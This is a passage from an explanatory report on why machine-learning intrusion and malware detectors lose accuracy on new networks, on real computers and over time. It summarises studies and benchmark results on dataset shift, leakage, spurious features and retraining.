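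- The share of attacks may change, which is called label shift. If attacks made up a tenth of the training flows but only one in 10,000 at the hospital, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless flows will produce almost nothing but false alarms.
- The meaning of the same input may change, which is often called concept shift. A 50-gigabyte upload to an outside server at 2 a.m. may be data theft at the firm and the nightly backup at the hospital.

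More varied training data can help with the scanners but not with the backup, because nothing in the flow distinguishes the backup from theft. Moving a detector to another network usually brings all of these changes at once, but they can also happen on a single network over time.

### A limit on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after such a move. Without a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it reads:

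error on the new network ≤ error on the old network + d/2 + λ

The error on the old network is the share of flows there that the detector misjudges. If the detector classifies 99 per cent of the accounting firm's flows correctly, this term is 0.01.

The distance d depends on both the traffic and the type of model. Any two models of that type disagree about some share of the firm's flows and some share of the hospital's. The distance is twice the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. The scanners' image files increase d if two detectors that nearly always agree at the firm disagree about them.

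Estimating d requires no labels for the hospital's traffic, because d depends only on where detectors disagree. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell which network a flow came from. If the best such classifier does no better than chance, d is 0. If it misclassifies 35 per cent of the flows from each network, d is 2 × (1 − 0.35 − 0.35), or 0.6. In theory, the classifier must be able to pick out exactly the flows on which two detectors disagree, so it is somewhat more complex than the detectors.

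The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on the two networks. If one set of rules can separate attacks from ordinary traffic at both the firm and the hospital, λ is close to zero. The 2 a.m. upload increases λ, because a model that judges the firm's upload correctly will misjudge the hospital's. Measuring λ requires labels from both places. If λ is 0.02 here, the detector's error at the hospital is at most 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.02, or 33 per cent.

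The proof compares the detector with that best shared model. On the new network, the detector's error is at most the shared model's error plus the share of flows on which the two disagree. That share is at most d/2 higher than on the old network, where it can't exceed the sum of their errors. Adding these amounts gives the limit.

The limit shows how a detector can score 99 per cent on one network and fail on another, but it doesn't predict how large the failure will be. If a classifier can tell the two networks' flows apart perfectly, d/2 is 1 and the limit allows any error on the second network, even though the detector may work well there. And where attacks are rare, a detector that misses all of them can still have a low error and a high accuracy.

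### Holding out whole attack campaigns

Campos worked mainly with CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used intrusion datasets. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it for 40 hours across five days. It mixes ordinary traffic with staged attacks such as password guessing, port scans (probing a machine for open services) and denial of service (flooding a server until it can't respond).

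Campos first used the usual method of shuffling all the flows, training on 70 per cent of them and testing on the rest. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.997. But a single password-guessing campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and shuffling puts some in the training set and others in the test set. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training.

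In a stricter test, Campos trained on all but one campaign and tested on the one left out. The collection doesn't mark where campaigns begin and end, so Campos used days to approximate some of them. The table gives the best result in each test for distinguishing attack from no attack. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, as does LightGBM, the software behind the EMBER2024 malware model.

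| Test | Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 data, shuffled | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 2017 data, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| Corrected 2017 data, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| 2018 data, campaigns held out | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

In the stricter test on the original data, the best model missed more than half of the attacks. A model that also classified attacks by type missed every infiltration flow and identified only 0.5 per cent of the password guessing.

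Leakage makes the shuffled score too high, but that explains only part of the drop. The held-out campaigns often used unfamiliar tools. Each of the five denial-of-service campaigns, for example, used a different program. Campos also limited tree depth and trained on fewer harmless flows in the stricter test. The much better result on the corrected data suggests that errors in the original data caused much of the drop.

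A year after the first recording, the institute staged similar attacks on a network of several hundred machines in Amazon's cloud. Campos trained models on one year's data and tested them on the other's.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
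| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |

After training on the 2017 data, XGBoost detected only 23.5 per cent of the 2018 attacks, while the random forest detected 68.3 per cent. When the models were trained on the 2018 data and tested on held-out campaigns, XGBoost detected 42.9 per cent and the random forest 68.6 per cent. Training on the other network instead of on other campaigns from the same network therefore lowered XGBoost's recall by almost half but made little difference to the random forest. Campos used the uncorrected data for these comparisons, which makes it harder to say how much of the loss came from the change of network.

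### Features that identify the laboratory

Campos's models recognised cross-site scripting in the 2018 data surprisingly well. In this attack, someone gets a website to pass malicious code to other visitors' browsers. Defenders normally recognise it by suspicious text in web requests, but flow records don't contain that text.

Campos suspects that the models relied on packet timing, flow lengths or byte counts produced by the way the institute generated the attacks. These would be spurious features, like the app-store address in the Android test, and a model that relied on them would probably miss the same attack made with other tools. Campos didn't test this explanation, and the data contain only 230 such flows. Automated attack tools may also have distinctive timing on real networks, so the pattern may be partly genuine.

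Holding out campaigns doesn't remove a spurious feature that all the campaigns share. On UNSW-NB15, another collection, Campos's random forest still scored 99.3 per cent in the stricter test (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on harmless traffic). Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that a packet's "time to live" is almost enough by itself to separate attacks from harmless traffic in this collection. This counter starts at a value set by the sending computer's operating system and falls by one at each router, so it reveals more about which machine sent the packet than about what that machine was doing. A detector that used it could do well on every campaign from that laboratory and fail on other networks.

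Laboratory recordings sometimes make an attack far too conspicuous. Arp and colleagues examined a two-hour recording of the botnet malware Mirai spreading through a network of twelve machines. The recording's creators had used it to test Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to a group of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets in ten-second windows and raises an alarm when the count leaves its normal range. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the rule caught 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2 per cent. All harmless activity also seemed to stop when the attack began, which would be odd on a real network. Arp and colleagues don't claim that packet counting would catch Mirai in practice, where an infection would be a tiny part of the traffic.

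### Tests on industrial and Internet-of-Things networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four models small enough to run on cheap industrial hardware. The training data came from Edge-IIoTset, a collection recorded on a testbed of connected devices. On held-out data from the same testbed, every model had an F1 of about 0.97. Without retraining, they scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, a collection from 104 other devices, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed.

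Only two of the four models scored higher on the Gotham data than a detector that flagged everything would have, and none did on the WUSTL data. Such a detector would have scored about 0.19 on Gotham, where attacks made up 10.6 per cent of the data, and about 0.14 on WUSTL, where they made up 7.3 per cent. The decision tree caught 97.6 per cent of the WUSTL attacks, but only by flagging about 99 per cent of all traffic.

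Hakim and colleagues trace the failure to ports, the numbers that tell a computer which service a connection is for. Earlier researchers had found that the destination port alone could give high accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. To stop models from relying on port numbers, Hakim and colleagues replaced each number with one of four broad categories, but the two models they examined then relied mainly on the categories. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port. The port was absent from 40.5 per cent of the attack traffic in the training data, but only 0.42 per cent on Gotham and 0.09 per cent on WUSTL.

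Hakim and colleagues also tested the models on samples with a larger share of attacks. The decision tree's F1 on WUSTL rose from 0.134 to 0.530, while its recall stayed the same. Label shift can therefore change a score greatly even when the model detects the same proportion of attacks. They call these samples balanced and conclude that balancing can reverse which network looks harder. But their precision and recall figures imply that attacks made up about 37 per cent of the balanced WUSTL sample and only 10 per cent of the Gotham one, so the comparison between networks is unreliable.

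Some of the failure comes from the design of the test. Hakim and colleagues kept only 16 simple features to make the three collections comparable, and they filled in zeros for the four that the WUSTL data lacked. But adding 14,805 labelled examples from Gotham to the decision tree's training data raised its F1 on Gotham from 0.170 to 0.638. The features therefore held useful information that the model couldn't have learned from the first network. The other models gained less, and one gained nothing.

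Hossain, Khan and colleagues found a similarly large drop in accuracy between UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a collection of Internet-of-Things traffic (*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, 2026). Their random forest was 95.08 per cent accurate when trained and tested on UNSW-NB15, and 99.79 per cent accurate when trained and tested on TON_IoT. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, its accuracy was 38.07 per cent in one direction and 39.54 per cent in the other. The collections share only seven features, so the models had fewer features to use in the cross-tests.

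A logistic regression, a simple linear model, was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged nearly every flow as an attack, including nearly all the harmless ones. That would explain its score of 77.79 per cent, an apparent exception to the trend, since about 78 per cent of the test flows were attacks.

### Why intrusion detection is unusually hard

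Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) gave general reasons for such failures before any of these collections existed. Machine learning already worked well for spam filtering, product recommendations and reading printed text, but despite years of research, few organisations used it to detect intrusions.

"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but intrusion researchers often hoped to train detectors only on normal traffic and treat everything else as an attack. This "closed world" assumption works only if the examples of normal traffic are nearly complete.

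Even on one network, the amount of data, the mix of applications and the length of connections can change greatly within hours. An anomaly detector must also distinguish harmful traffic from traffic that is merely unusual, a problem that Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. This requires knowing the local rules, since file sharing may be normal at a university and forbidden at a company. In Ben-David and colleagues' error bound, varied traffic increases d, the difference between the two networks' data, and conflicting local rules increase λ, the lowest combined error that a single detector can achieve on both networks.

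Mistakes also do more harm than in most other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation matters little, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can be very expensive. Detectors are hard to test because network traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely publish it. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to focus on a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to find out why a detector works before trusting its score.

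A decade later, Arp and colleagues catalogued ten common pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning:

- In collecting data, researchers use unrepresentative samples or inaccurate labels.
- In training, they let the model use information it wouldn't have in practice (data snooping), overlook spurious features, or tune settings on the test data.
- In measuring performance, they omit simple methods for comparison, choose unsuitable measures, or ignore how rare attacks are.
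- In preparing for real use, they test only in the laboratory or don't consider attackers who target the model.

Each of the 30 papers Arp and colleagues reviewed had at least three of these problems, and 73 per cent had at least some data snooping. The papers discussed the problems in only 22 per cent of the cases where they occurred. Spurious features appeared in 20 per cent of the papers, but the true share may be higher, because many papers don't examine how their models reach decisions. Only four of the 30 papers were about network intrusion, so the percentages describe security research in general. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 92 per cent of the 49 who replied agreed that laboratory-only testing is common in the field.

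### Bad data or real differences?

Some of the worst results come from faulty data. For CIC-IDS2017, the institute used the program CICFlowMeter to turn recorded packets into flows. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that a timing flaw made the program end connections incorrectly, and that it also miscalculated and duplicated features and misidentified protocols. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that the institute implemented one of the denial-of-service attacks incorrectly.

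In Campos's stricter test, the best recall was 47.4 per cent on the original version and 91.2 per cent on the corrected one. Faulty data therefore probably explains most of the drop on this collection. However, Campos also removed failed attacks from the corrected version, which may have raised recall if those attacks are harder to detect.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses the corrected data to measure how well detectors recognise a kind of attack that is missing from their training. Zaro removed another 384,774 duplicate or contradictory flows, set each detector to flag 1 per cent of harmless traffic, and left one family of attacks, such as port scans, out of training at a time.

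| Model | Familiar attacks detected | Unseen families detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

The network, recording software and labelling stayed the same, so this loss reflects real differences between kinds of attack. Leakage explains little of it, because three of the models still caught between 96.2 and 99.8 per cent of familiar attacks when Zaro trained them on earlier flows and tested them on later ones. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic didn't eliminate the loss, which fits Sommer and Paxson's argument.

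XGBoost's 40.2 per cent is also far below its 91.2 per cent recall in Campos's test on corrected data. The tests differ in several ways (for example, Zaro gives every family equal weight), but the contrast suggests that a detector is much better at detecting a new tool for a familiar kind of attack than a new kind of attack.

Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the held-out attack families only as a check. The detectors caught 90.9 to 99.7 per cent of the altered attacks even when the most effective realistic alteration was used, so the substitute was far too easy. Resistance to adversarial inputs is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will handle unfamiliar attacks. Hakim and colleagues also found no connection between how well their models resisted tampering and how well they performed on other networks.

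Some attacks are similar enough across networks for a detector to recognise them. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) found that detectors missed most attacks from other networks. But one detector reached an F1 score of 82 per cent on botnet attacks even though its training data contained none, and another did very well on denial-of-service attacks that used different methods from those it had learned.

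A detector can also retain much of its ability to tell attacks from harmless traffic and still miss nearly all attacks because its threshold is wrong. Bouke and colleagues trained a model on Monday to Thursday of CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on Friday, when most of the attacks were floods and port scans. It detected 8.2 per cent of the attacks. It still scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless flow about 84 per cent of the time, but most of the attacks' scores had fallen below the old threshold. Fitting the threshold to the training data didn't help. A lower one would have caught more attacks, but the defender would need labelled local traffic to choose it well.

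Corrected data still come from a simulated network. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared several synthetic collections with traffic from real networks and found clear statistical differences, larger for some collections than others. A detector could therefore do well on corrected benchmarks and still lose accuracy on the first real network it monitors.

The loss in performance from changing only the network is the hardest part to estimate, because the recording software, the available features or the attacks usually changed too in the cross-network tests. Campos's two recordings come closest to a fair comparison, because the institute used the same flow software and largely the same attack tools for both. Between those recordings, one model lost almost nothing and another lost nearly half of its recall, so a buyer can't predict the loss without testing the detector on the new network.

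## Why do malware detectors do worse on real computers and as time passes?

Malware detectors, like intrusion detectors, often run in conditions their training data didn't cover. Developers usually train behavioural detectors on programs run in a sandbox, while customers run programs on ordinary computers with different software, different settings and a person at the keyboard. Malware and legitimate software also keep changing after training ends, which causes a distribution shift that researchers call concept drift.

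### From the sandbox to real computers

An antivirus product usually checks a program in stages. It compares the file with lists of known programs and with signatures, and may then apply a learned detector to the file's contents. If these checks are inconclusive, the program runs and a behavioural detector classifies it by what it does. Running it in a sandbox first would take too long, so the detector has to use the program's behaviour on the customer's machine.

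Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how well learned detectors do at this last stage. They used about a million traces, which are records of a program's actions, such as creating files and starting other programs. A security company collected the traces from customers' Windows computers in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces covered 26,000 programs that the company's earlier checks had failed to classify, of which only about 900 were malware.

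Kaya and colleagues gathered traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained three kinds of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones, with thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of harmless programs. The table gives approximate results for the best of the three.

| Trained on | Tested on | Malware caught |
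|---|---|---:|
| Sandbox traces | Sandbox traces | 95% |
| Sandbox traces | Traces from real computers | 17% |
| Traces from real computers | Traces from real computers | 49% |

Even the two lower figures are somewhat too high. Kaya and colleagues had too little malware from real computers to set some aside for choosing among versions of each network, so they averaged the results of the 20 versions that did best on the test data. When they chose versions by sandbox results instead, as a developer without customer data would have to, the sandbox-trained detector caught only 8 to 14 per cent of the malware on real computers.

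These rates describe only one stage of a product. If the earlier checks stopped 95 per cent of all malware and the behavioural detector caught 49 per cent of the rest, the product would stop about 97.5 per cent. But anything that reaches the last stage is already running on someone's computer, and all the malware in these traces had caused real infections.

More data would help, though probably not enough. In a separate test, Kaya and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of their traces from real computers, and detection rose from 35 to 41 to 46 per cent. If each further doubling of the data added another five points, matching the sandbox result would take about a thousand times as much.

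### Earlier checks leave the hard cases

Researchers usually test behavioural detectors on large public malware collections, which include many old and well-known families. In a real product, signatures would catch much of this malware before the behavioural detector was needed. To estimate how much this matters, Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware in the sandbox test so that each family had the same share as in the traces from real computers. With the same detector and sandbox, detection fell from 93.2 to 63.2 per cent.

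Much of the fall came from malware that antivirus products flag without placing it in a known family. It made up 23.8 per cent of the malware on real computers but only 4.8 per cent in the sandbox collection, and the detector caught only 38.4 per cent of it even in the sandbox. Without this group, the change in mix still lowered detection from 95.6 to 72.1 per cent. The earlier checks may have a larger effect than this, because the members of a family that get past them may also be harder to recognise than the rest.

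The harmless programs at this stage are also hard to classify. Almost 8 per cent of the harmless programs in the test from real computers came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were Windows Defender updates, which make sensitive changes to the computer. The detector gave them scores almost two and a half times as high as the average harmless program's, which makes it harder to keep false alarms at 1 per cent without missing malware.

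Researchers often make their tests easier by leaving out files on which antivirus products disagree. Kaya and colleagues defined these as programs flagged by at least one but fewer than 20 products, and more than a quarter of the test programs from real computers fell into this group. Discarding them would have raised the detection rate from 49.5 to 66.9 per cent.

The EMBER2024 files that every VirusTotal product missed at first are a similar set of hard cases for detectors that examine files without running them. Concept drift can't be the main reason the EMBER2024 model did so much worse on them, because Joyce and colleagues drew the files from all 64 weeks of their collection, including the 52 weeks that supplied the training data. Many VirusTotal products rely partly on machine learning, so a file that gets past all of them is likely to be difficult for another learned detector.

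### The same program behaves differently

The selection of hard cases explains only part of the gap. With the same mix of malware families, the detector caught 63 per cent of malware in the sandbox. On real computers, it caught 49 per cent when trained there and 17 per cent when trained in a sandbox. Kaya and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to programs behaving differently from one machine to another.

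They measured these differences by compressing pairs of traces together. Similar traces compress well because they repeat each other, so their distance is near 0, while unrelated traces have a distance near 1. The table shows average distances between traces of related programs, using one of the two sandboxes.

| Programs | Within the sandbox | Between real computers | Sandbox to real computer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
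| WannaCry (ransomware) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Emotet (banking malware) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Opera (web browser) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Roblox (game platform) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The Roblox launcher shows how such differences arise. On real computers, it either downloaded a long list of game files or started a game, depending on what the user did. In one sandbox, it only downloaded files. In the other, it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. No game started in either sandbox, so a detector trained on data from them would have had no example of the launcher's most ordinary use.

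Malware's behavior varies even more between computers. Some malware runs only if the computer has a particular flaw, and botnet malware does whatever its operator commands. A detector trained on data from real computers gave noticeably different scores to the same malware on different machines, so it could catch a program on one computer and miss it on another.

### What a detector learns from a sandbox

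Sandboxes also introduce spurious features. In one sandbox, 3 per cent of the training programs interacted with Spotify, and all of them were malware. Kaya and colleagues think the sandbox's operator had installed Spotify to make the machine look like an ordinary American computer, and malware that spreads by infecting other programs had then attacked it. In the other sandbox, 9 per cent of the programs interacted with a Chinese web browser, which was a spurious feature of the same kind. On real computers, few programs interacted with either application, and those in the training data were all harmless.

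Another misleading pattern comes from malware that stops early when it detects a sandbox, leaving a short trace. Short sandbox traces are therefore much more likely to come from malware, and the detector learned to give them high scores. On real computers, where the malware has no reason to stop, short traces were no more suspicious than long ones.

To see how much this affected detection, Kaya and colleagues separated malware families whose traces were shorter in the sandbox than on real computers, a sign of hiding, from the other families. In the sandbox, the detector caught 89.8 per cent of programs from the families that seemed to hide and 83.0 per cent of programs from the others. On real computers, it caught 20.4 and 23.3 per cent. The reversal fits the explanation, but the high scores for short traces are better evidence, because the real-computer data included only 49 programs from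 the families that seemed to hide and the difference there amounts to one or two programs.

### What the remedies recovered

Kaya and colleagues tried to correct these problems one at a time. For the sandbox-trained detector, they changed the mix of training malware to match the families found on real computers, which raised detection from 16.7 to 20.0 per cent. Giving every family equal weight instead made the detector slightly worse. There were more than 600 families, and many family names were unreliable.

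For the detector trained on real computers, they addressed uncertain labels. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data counted as malware because more than five antivirus products had flagged them, while none of the 29 in the test data did. Training on a firm label of 1 for such programs teaches the detector to distrust Roblox. Kaya and colleagues replaced the firm labels with graded ones:

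label = min((d/20)^0.75, 1)

Here d is the number of products that flagged the program. A program flagged by five products gets a label of about 0.35, and one flagged by 20 or more gets 1. Using these labels raised detection only from 49.5 to 50.6 per cent for the best kind of network. Detection rose more, from 43.5 to 49.2 per cent, for a more complex network, which had probably fitted the wrong labels more closely.

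The last remedy was to train the network to treat different traces of the same program alike. A neural network turns each trace into an internal list of numbers before it calculates a score. Kaya and colleagues rewarded the network during training when two traces of one program produced similar lists:

training loss = ordinary loss − α × average similarity

Training minimises the loss, and α sets how much the similarity counts. For the sandbox-trained detector, each pair had one trace from each of the two sandboxes, so a feature that appeared in only one sandbox, such as Spotify, became less useful. Its detection rate rose from 20.0 to 21.6 per cent. The other detector used pairs from different real computers, and its rate rose from 50.6 to 51.8 per cent.

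Together, the remedies brought the two detectors to about 22 and 52 per cent. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the most promising approach is to train on data from real computers, which in practice only security companies can collect on a large scale. The exact percentages come from one company's customers in 2018, but today's products still check programs in stages, and malware still evades sandboxes.

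### Testing in order of time

Many malware studies hid the effect of time by shuffling their data. A detector might then train on malware from 2016 and be tested on a close relative from 2014, which is impossible in real use. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out rules for a fairer test:

- Every program in the training data must be older than every program in the test data.
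- The harmless and malicious programs must come from the same periods. If the malware is older, a detector can do well by recognising old software, for instance by the absence of newer Android functions.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which Pendlebury and colleagues put at about 10 per cent for Android apps.

They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps, training detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016. The detectors included DREBIN and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app's functions call one another.

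| Test | DREBIN (F1) | MaMaDroid (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| In time order, 90% malware in training and test data | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows how an unrealistic mixture of malware and harmless apps can hide the decline in performance. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested the same detectors on data with 10 per cent malware, F1 fell to 0.45 for DREBIN and 0.30 for MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 from a test in which 86 per cent of the apps were malware.

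Shuffling also lets a detector train on members of almost every malware family in the test, but some of the malware it encounters in use will belong to new families. Pendlebury and colleagues left out the roughly 13 per cent of apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, so even their time-ordered results may be better than a deployed detector could achieve.

### Twelve years of Android apps

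In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed detectors over a much longer period. Their dataset contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. About 37 per cent are malware. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. The table shows the results for LightGBM, the tree-building software also used for the EMBER2024 model.

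| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The share of malware missed is a better measure of the decline than F1 because the data include so little malware from the later years. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious apps a year but found only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. If the detector caught all 23 but also flagged 1.3 per cent of the harmless apps from 2025, or about 580 apps, its F1 for that year would be only about 0.07. The average F1 for 2018 to 2025 gives that year the same weight as any other.

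The decline was also uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. On another Android collection, API Graph, the F1 of a similar LightGBM model fell from 0.86 to 0.67 after one year and then averaged 0.68 over the next four years. So a detector's age alone doesn't predict how much malware it will miss.

Changes in the malware probably explain much of the loss. In 2013, about 3 per cent of the malicious apps belonged to no recurring family, but by 2020 the share was 66 per cent. The detector also flagged fewer harmless apps as it aged, so it did worse mainly because newer malware no longer resembled the malware in its training data.

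### How uncertain labels affect the results

Some of the apparent decline could come from wrong labels. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four VirusTotal products had flagged it, but the products' verdicts change. When the researchers checked again, 5.2 per cent of the apps from 2017 that had counted as malware were no longer flagged by any product. Requiring ten products instead of four would avoid many doubtful cases but also remove 58 per cent of the malware from the dataset.

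Haque and colleagues tested the effect of doubtful labels by building ten versions of the dataset. Each version kept all the harmless apps but only the malware flagged by a specific number of products, from four in the first version to 13 in the last. When exactly four products had flagged the malware, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.85 on apps from the training years to 0.24 on apps from 2016 and 2017. When 13 had flagged it, which should make the labels much more reliable, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.21. Doubtful labels therefore can't account for most of the decline.

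Labelling errors cause more trouble when a company updates its detector. Kaya and colleagues note that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle, so the company must either retrain immediately on provisional labels or wait and train on old malware. In their training data, early and later labels agreed for 97 to 98 per cent of programs, which suggests the problem is small overall. But they could find early labels for only about a quarter of the programs from real computers, and errors are most likely among the borderline programs that reach the last stage.

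### Retraining with few or no new labels

The usual response to concept drift is to retrain the detector regularly on recent examples. This helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier Android study, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Retraining also requires someone to label new files, by hand or by running them in a sandbox, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer labels.

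A company can wait to retrain its detector until the data appear to have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared this with no retraining and with retraining at fixed intervals. Their best method learns what most of the data look like and signals drift when the proportion of unusual files shifts. It needs no labels to detect drift, though each update still needs labelled examples. Across four kinds of model and 20 combinations of malware families, retraining in response to such signals was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining at fixed intervals, with far fewer updates.

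Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, tried to do without any new labels. Their system starts with labelled malware from March to May 2024 and unlabelled files from a later month. It turns each file into a small greyscale picture and trains a network to tell malware from harmless files, while discouraging it from keeping information that separates old files from new ones. This aims to shrink d, the distance between the two sets of data in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound.

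The network then predicts labels for the new files. The system keeps a prediction only if the network's confidence is at least 95 per cent and the file resembles others with the same label. This kept 61 per cent of the files and raised the share of correct predictions from 79.8 to 88.2 per cent. Finally, the system trains a second network on the old labels and the predictions it kept, using a map of the possible paths through each program's code.

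Over five monthly tests from August to December 2024, the updated detector averaged 82 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.79. It was 7.6 to 12.6 percentage points more accurate than detectors that were never updated, and 2.8 to 4 points less accurate than detectors updated with correct labels for every new file. It roughly matched an earlier system that had received 300 labelled files.

That recovers most of the accuracy that labels could have added, but the result is still far from good enough for a product. About two-thirds of the test files were harmless, so a detector that called every file harmless would have been about 67 per cent accurate. Even with complete labels, accuracy reached only about 85 per cent. The test also left out changes in legitimate software, because the harmless files had no dates and Li and Bertino assumed that such files stay much the same. The method does worse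 when examples are scarce. Accuracy was 52.9 per cent in a test that involved sorting files into seven malware families and a harmless class, some of which had fewer than 60 new examples.

### Rules written by a language model

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses features that change more slowly. A malware author can easily change a file's size or the arrangement of its bytes, often without meaning to, but has fewer ways to make a program survive a restart or hide its files. Sandbox reports record such behaviour, but they are long and irregular, which makes them hard for ordinary models to process.

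When Saul and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge 1,000 sandbox reports, it caught 96.2 per cent of the malware but also flagged 8.8 per cent of the harmless programs. In one case it treated a change to the computer's internet proxy settings as a sign of malware. Such changes are unusual, but 158 of 7,006 harmless programs in the training data also made them.

The model was more useful for writing rules that software could check. Saul and colleagues had Gemini write 13,998 rules, each describing one suspicious behaviour, from 4,307 malicious programs. They discarded every rule that matched any of the 7,006 harmless programs or failed other basic checks, then grouped the remaining 8,648 by behaviour. A program that matches more than six groups is classed as malicious, one that matches none as harmless, and anything in between as uncertain.

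Saul and colleagues' complete system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, a conventional decision-tree model that examines the file, and Gemini's reading of the sandbox report. They built it using programs that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it on programs from the following 12 months. For comparison, they retrained the conventional model every month with correct labels for 1 per cent of the previous month's programs.

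| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless programs flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional model, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Conventional model, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Trident, never retrained | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The difference in the last months was larger than the averages show. Over the year, the conventional model's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's was 0.975 at the start and end. New malware families accounted for only part of the decline. In the last two months, the conventional model also missed about 15 per cent of malware from families it had trained on, compared with less than 5 per cent in most earlier months. The rules, with Gemini deciding the uncertain cases, missed between 3 and 7 per cent of malware from those families throughout the year.

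Gemini's training data were more recent than this malware, so the model might have memorised the programs or reports about them. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with malware first seen in 2026, after the model's training data ended. New rules written from 4,307 of these programs caught 93.9 per cent of another 589, close to the 94.2 per cent that the rules alone had caught in the older data. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier result. The new test doesn't show that rules from 2026 will keep working in later years, since all the malware came from the same year. It also couldn't measure false alarms, because the researchers had no recent harmless programs.

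Trident also depends on a sandbox. Most of the malware the rules missed left very little in the sandbox report, because it either detected the sandbox and hid or crashed. The conventional model can still catch some of these programs, since it doesn't need to run them. The sandbox can also take five minutes or more per program, so Trident can't replace a detector that has to judge programs as they run on customers' computers, where Kaya and colleagues found the largest losses.

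## Why can a harmful login, email or payment look ordinary?

The record of a harmful login, email or payment may match that of an ordinary one, because whether the act is harmful depends on whether the person had permission, what they intended, or what someone had told them beforehand.

### Four harmful acts that leave ordinary records

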